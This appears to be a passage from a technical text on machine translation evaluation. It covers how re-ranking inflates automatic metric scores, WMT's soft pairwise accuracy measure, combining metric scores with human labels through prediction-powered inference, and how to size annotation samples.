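In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that automatic scores may favour systems that use re-ranking. These systems produce several candidate translations and choose one using automatic quality estimates or by comparing the candidates with one another. This can turn a metric's random errors into systematic ones. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and a metric's scores for them vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will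 on average be about 0.077 above the mean. A system that always chooses the highest-scoring candidate gains that much on the metric without translating any better, and averaging over more texts will not remove the advantage.

Newer judges still perform differently when ranking systems than when judging single translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking systems, while older reference-based metrics did better on individual segments. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) cites these findings as evidence that the established metrics xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. That choice makes sense for comparing systems, but the 2025 results give less support for using such a judge to check single segments.

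WMT still relied on people to evaluate systems in 2026 (WMT, 2026). *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes how WMT also tests metrics separately on segments and on systems, then averages the two results. The measure for systems, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how clearly people and the metric distinguish each pair of systems. If a significance test gives a p-value of 0.03 with human scores and 0.30 with metric scores, the metric scores 1 − |0.03 − 0.30| = 0.73 for that pair.

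*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that the metric FACET gave edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3, better than any system, and translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Editing may really produce more polished translations, or FACET may give higher scores to text that resembles machine output. Human judgements are needed to tell which explanation is right. FACET's extra checking step changed the scores of 10.1% of 26,885 translations but hardly affected the ranking of the systems.

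### Combining a metric with human labels

Chaganty and colleagues proposed a way to use a metric without adopting its bias. Annotators score a random sample of a system's outputs, and the metric scores all of them. The combined estimate is

estimate = h + λ(m_rest − m_sample),

where h is the average human score for the sample, m_sample is the metric's average for the same outputs and m_rest is its average for the others. The number λ determines how much influence the metric has.

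Suppose annotators give 100 outputs an average of 0.70, while the metric averages 0.82 on those outputs and 0.80 on the other 900. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.82), or 0.68. The metric's average on the sample is 0.12 higher than the annotators', but this doesn't affect the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between the metric's two averages. That difference suggests the annotated outputs were slightly better than the rest, so the estimate is slightly below the human average.

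The formula is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the metric is. A better metric makes the estimate more precise, so developers need fewer human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgement, and γ is the variance due to disagreement between annotators divided by the variance in quality between outputs, the number of labels falls by a factor of

(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ).

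With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, this is 2/1.75, or 1.14, which saves 12.5% of the labels. Even a perfect metric would save only half of them when γ = 1, because the annotators' disagreement remains. In practice, Chaganty and colleagues saved 7% to 13% with 2018 metrics. Better annotation also helps, since γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36 when annotators corrected summaries instead of rating their overall quality.

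Statisticians have since developed this idea under the name prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses it to compare translation systems, replacing each score in the formula with the difference between two systems' scores on the same source text. With many unannotated texts, the share of human labels saved is about ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between the human and metric score differences. A correlation of 0.6 would save 36% of the labels. The sign of the correlation does not matter, because λ becomes negative when the correlation is negative, so even a metric that tends to score the worse translation higher can help.

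Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024 by repeatedly drawing small samples of the human scores and calculating 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human scores alone. With very small samples, however, the usual significance test can produce too many false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as an alternative, which does not rely on a normal approximation but assumes that the score differences are distributed symmetrically around their mean.

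### How many outputs to annotate

A developer who wants to separate two systems by their error rates can estimate the number of human labels in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = 7.85 × [r_A(1 − r_A) + r_B(1 − r_B)] / (r_A − r_B)²

annotated outputs, if the two samples are independent.

| True error rates | Annotated outputs per system |
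|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.30 | 290 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | 1,090 |
| 0.20 and 0.22 | 6,510 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. Translation studies have needed similar numbers of labels. Freitag and colleagues estimated that it would take 951 ratings per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to produce an MQM ranking close to the one from their full data. A fixed budget was more effective when translators rated three consecutive sentences from each of many documents instead of longer passages from fewer documents.

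The detector that put systems A and B in the wrong order can still reduce the annotation work. Its flags have a correlation with the human labels of 0.75 for system A and 0.44 for system B. Developers who use the flags in the combined formula, with a separate λ for each system, therefore need 56% fewer labels for A and 20% fewer for B. If the annotated samples are the same size and both systems have many unannotated outputs, the number of labels needed to distinguish the systems falls from 290 to about 190 each.

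Using the same source texts for both systems usually saves more. Some texts are harder than others, and a shared set prevents one system from getting more of the hard ones. In the data that Gao and colleagues studied, using different texts increased the variance of the human comparison by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

These calculations require the annotated outputs to be a random sample. If developers choose only outputs that the detector flagged, or outputs on which detectors disagree, the estimate will not apply to the system's ordinary outputs. The formula also requires the human labels to be correct. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators call a summary faithful because most of its sentences are. If so, the combined estimate will be too low by the same amount as the estimate from human labels alone.
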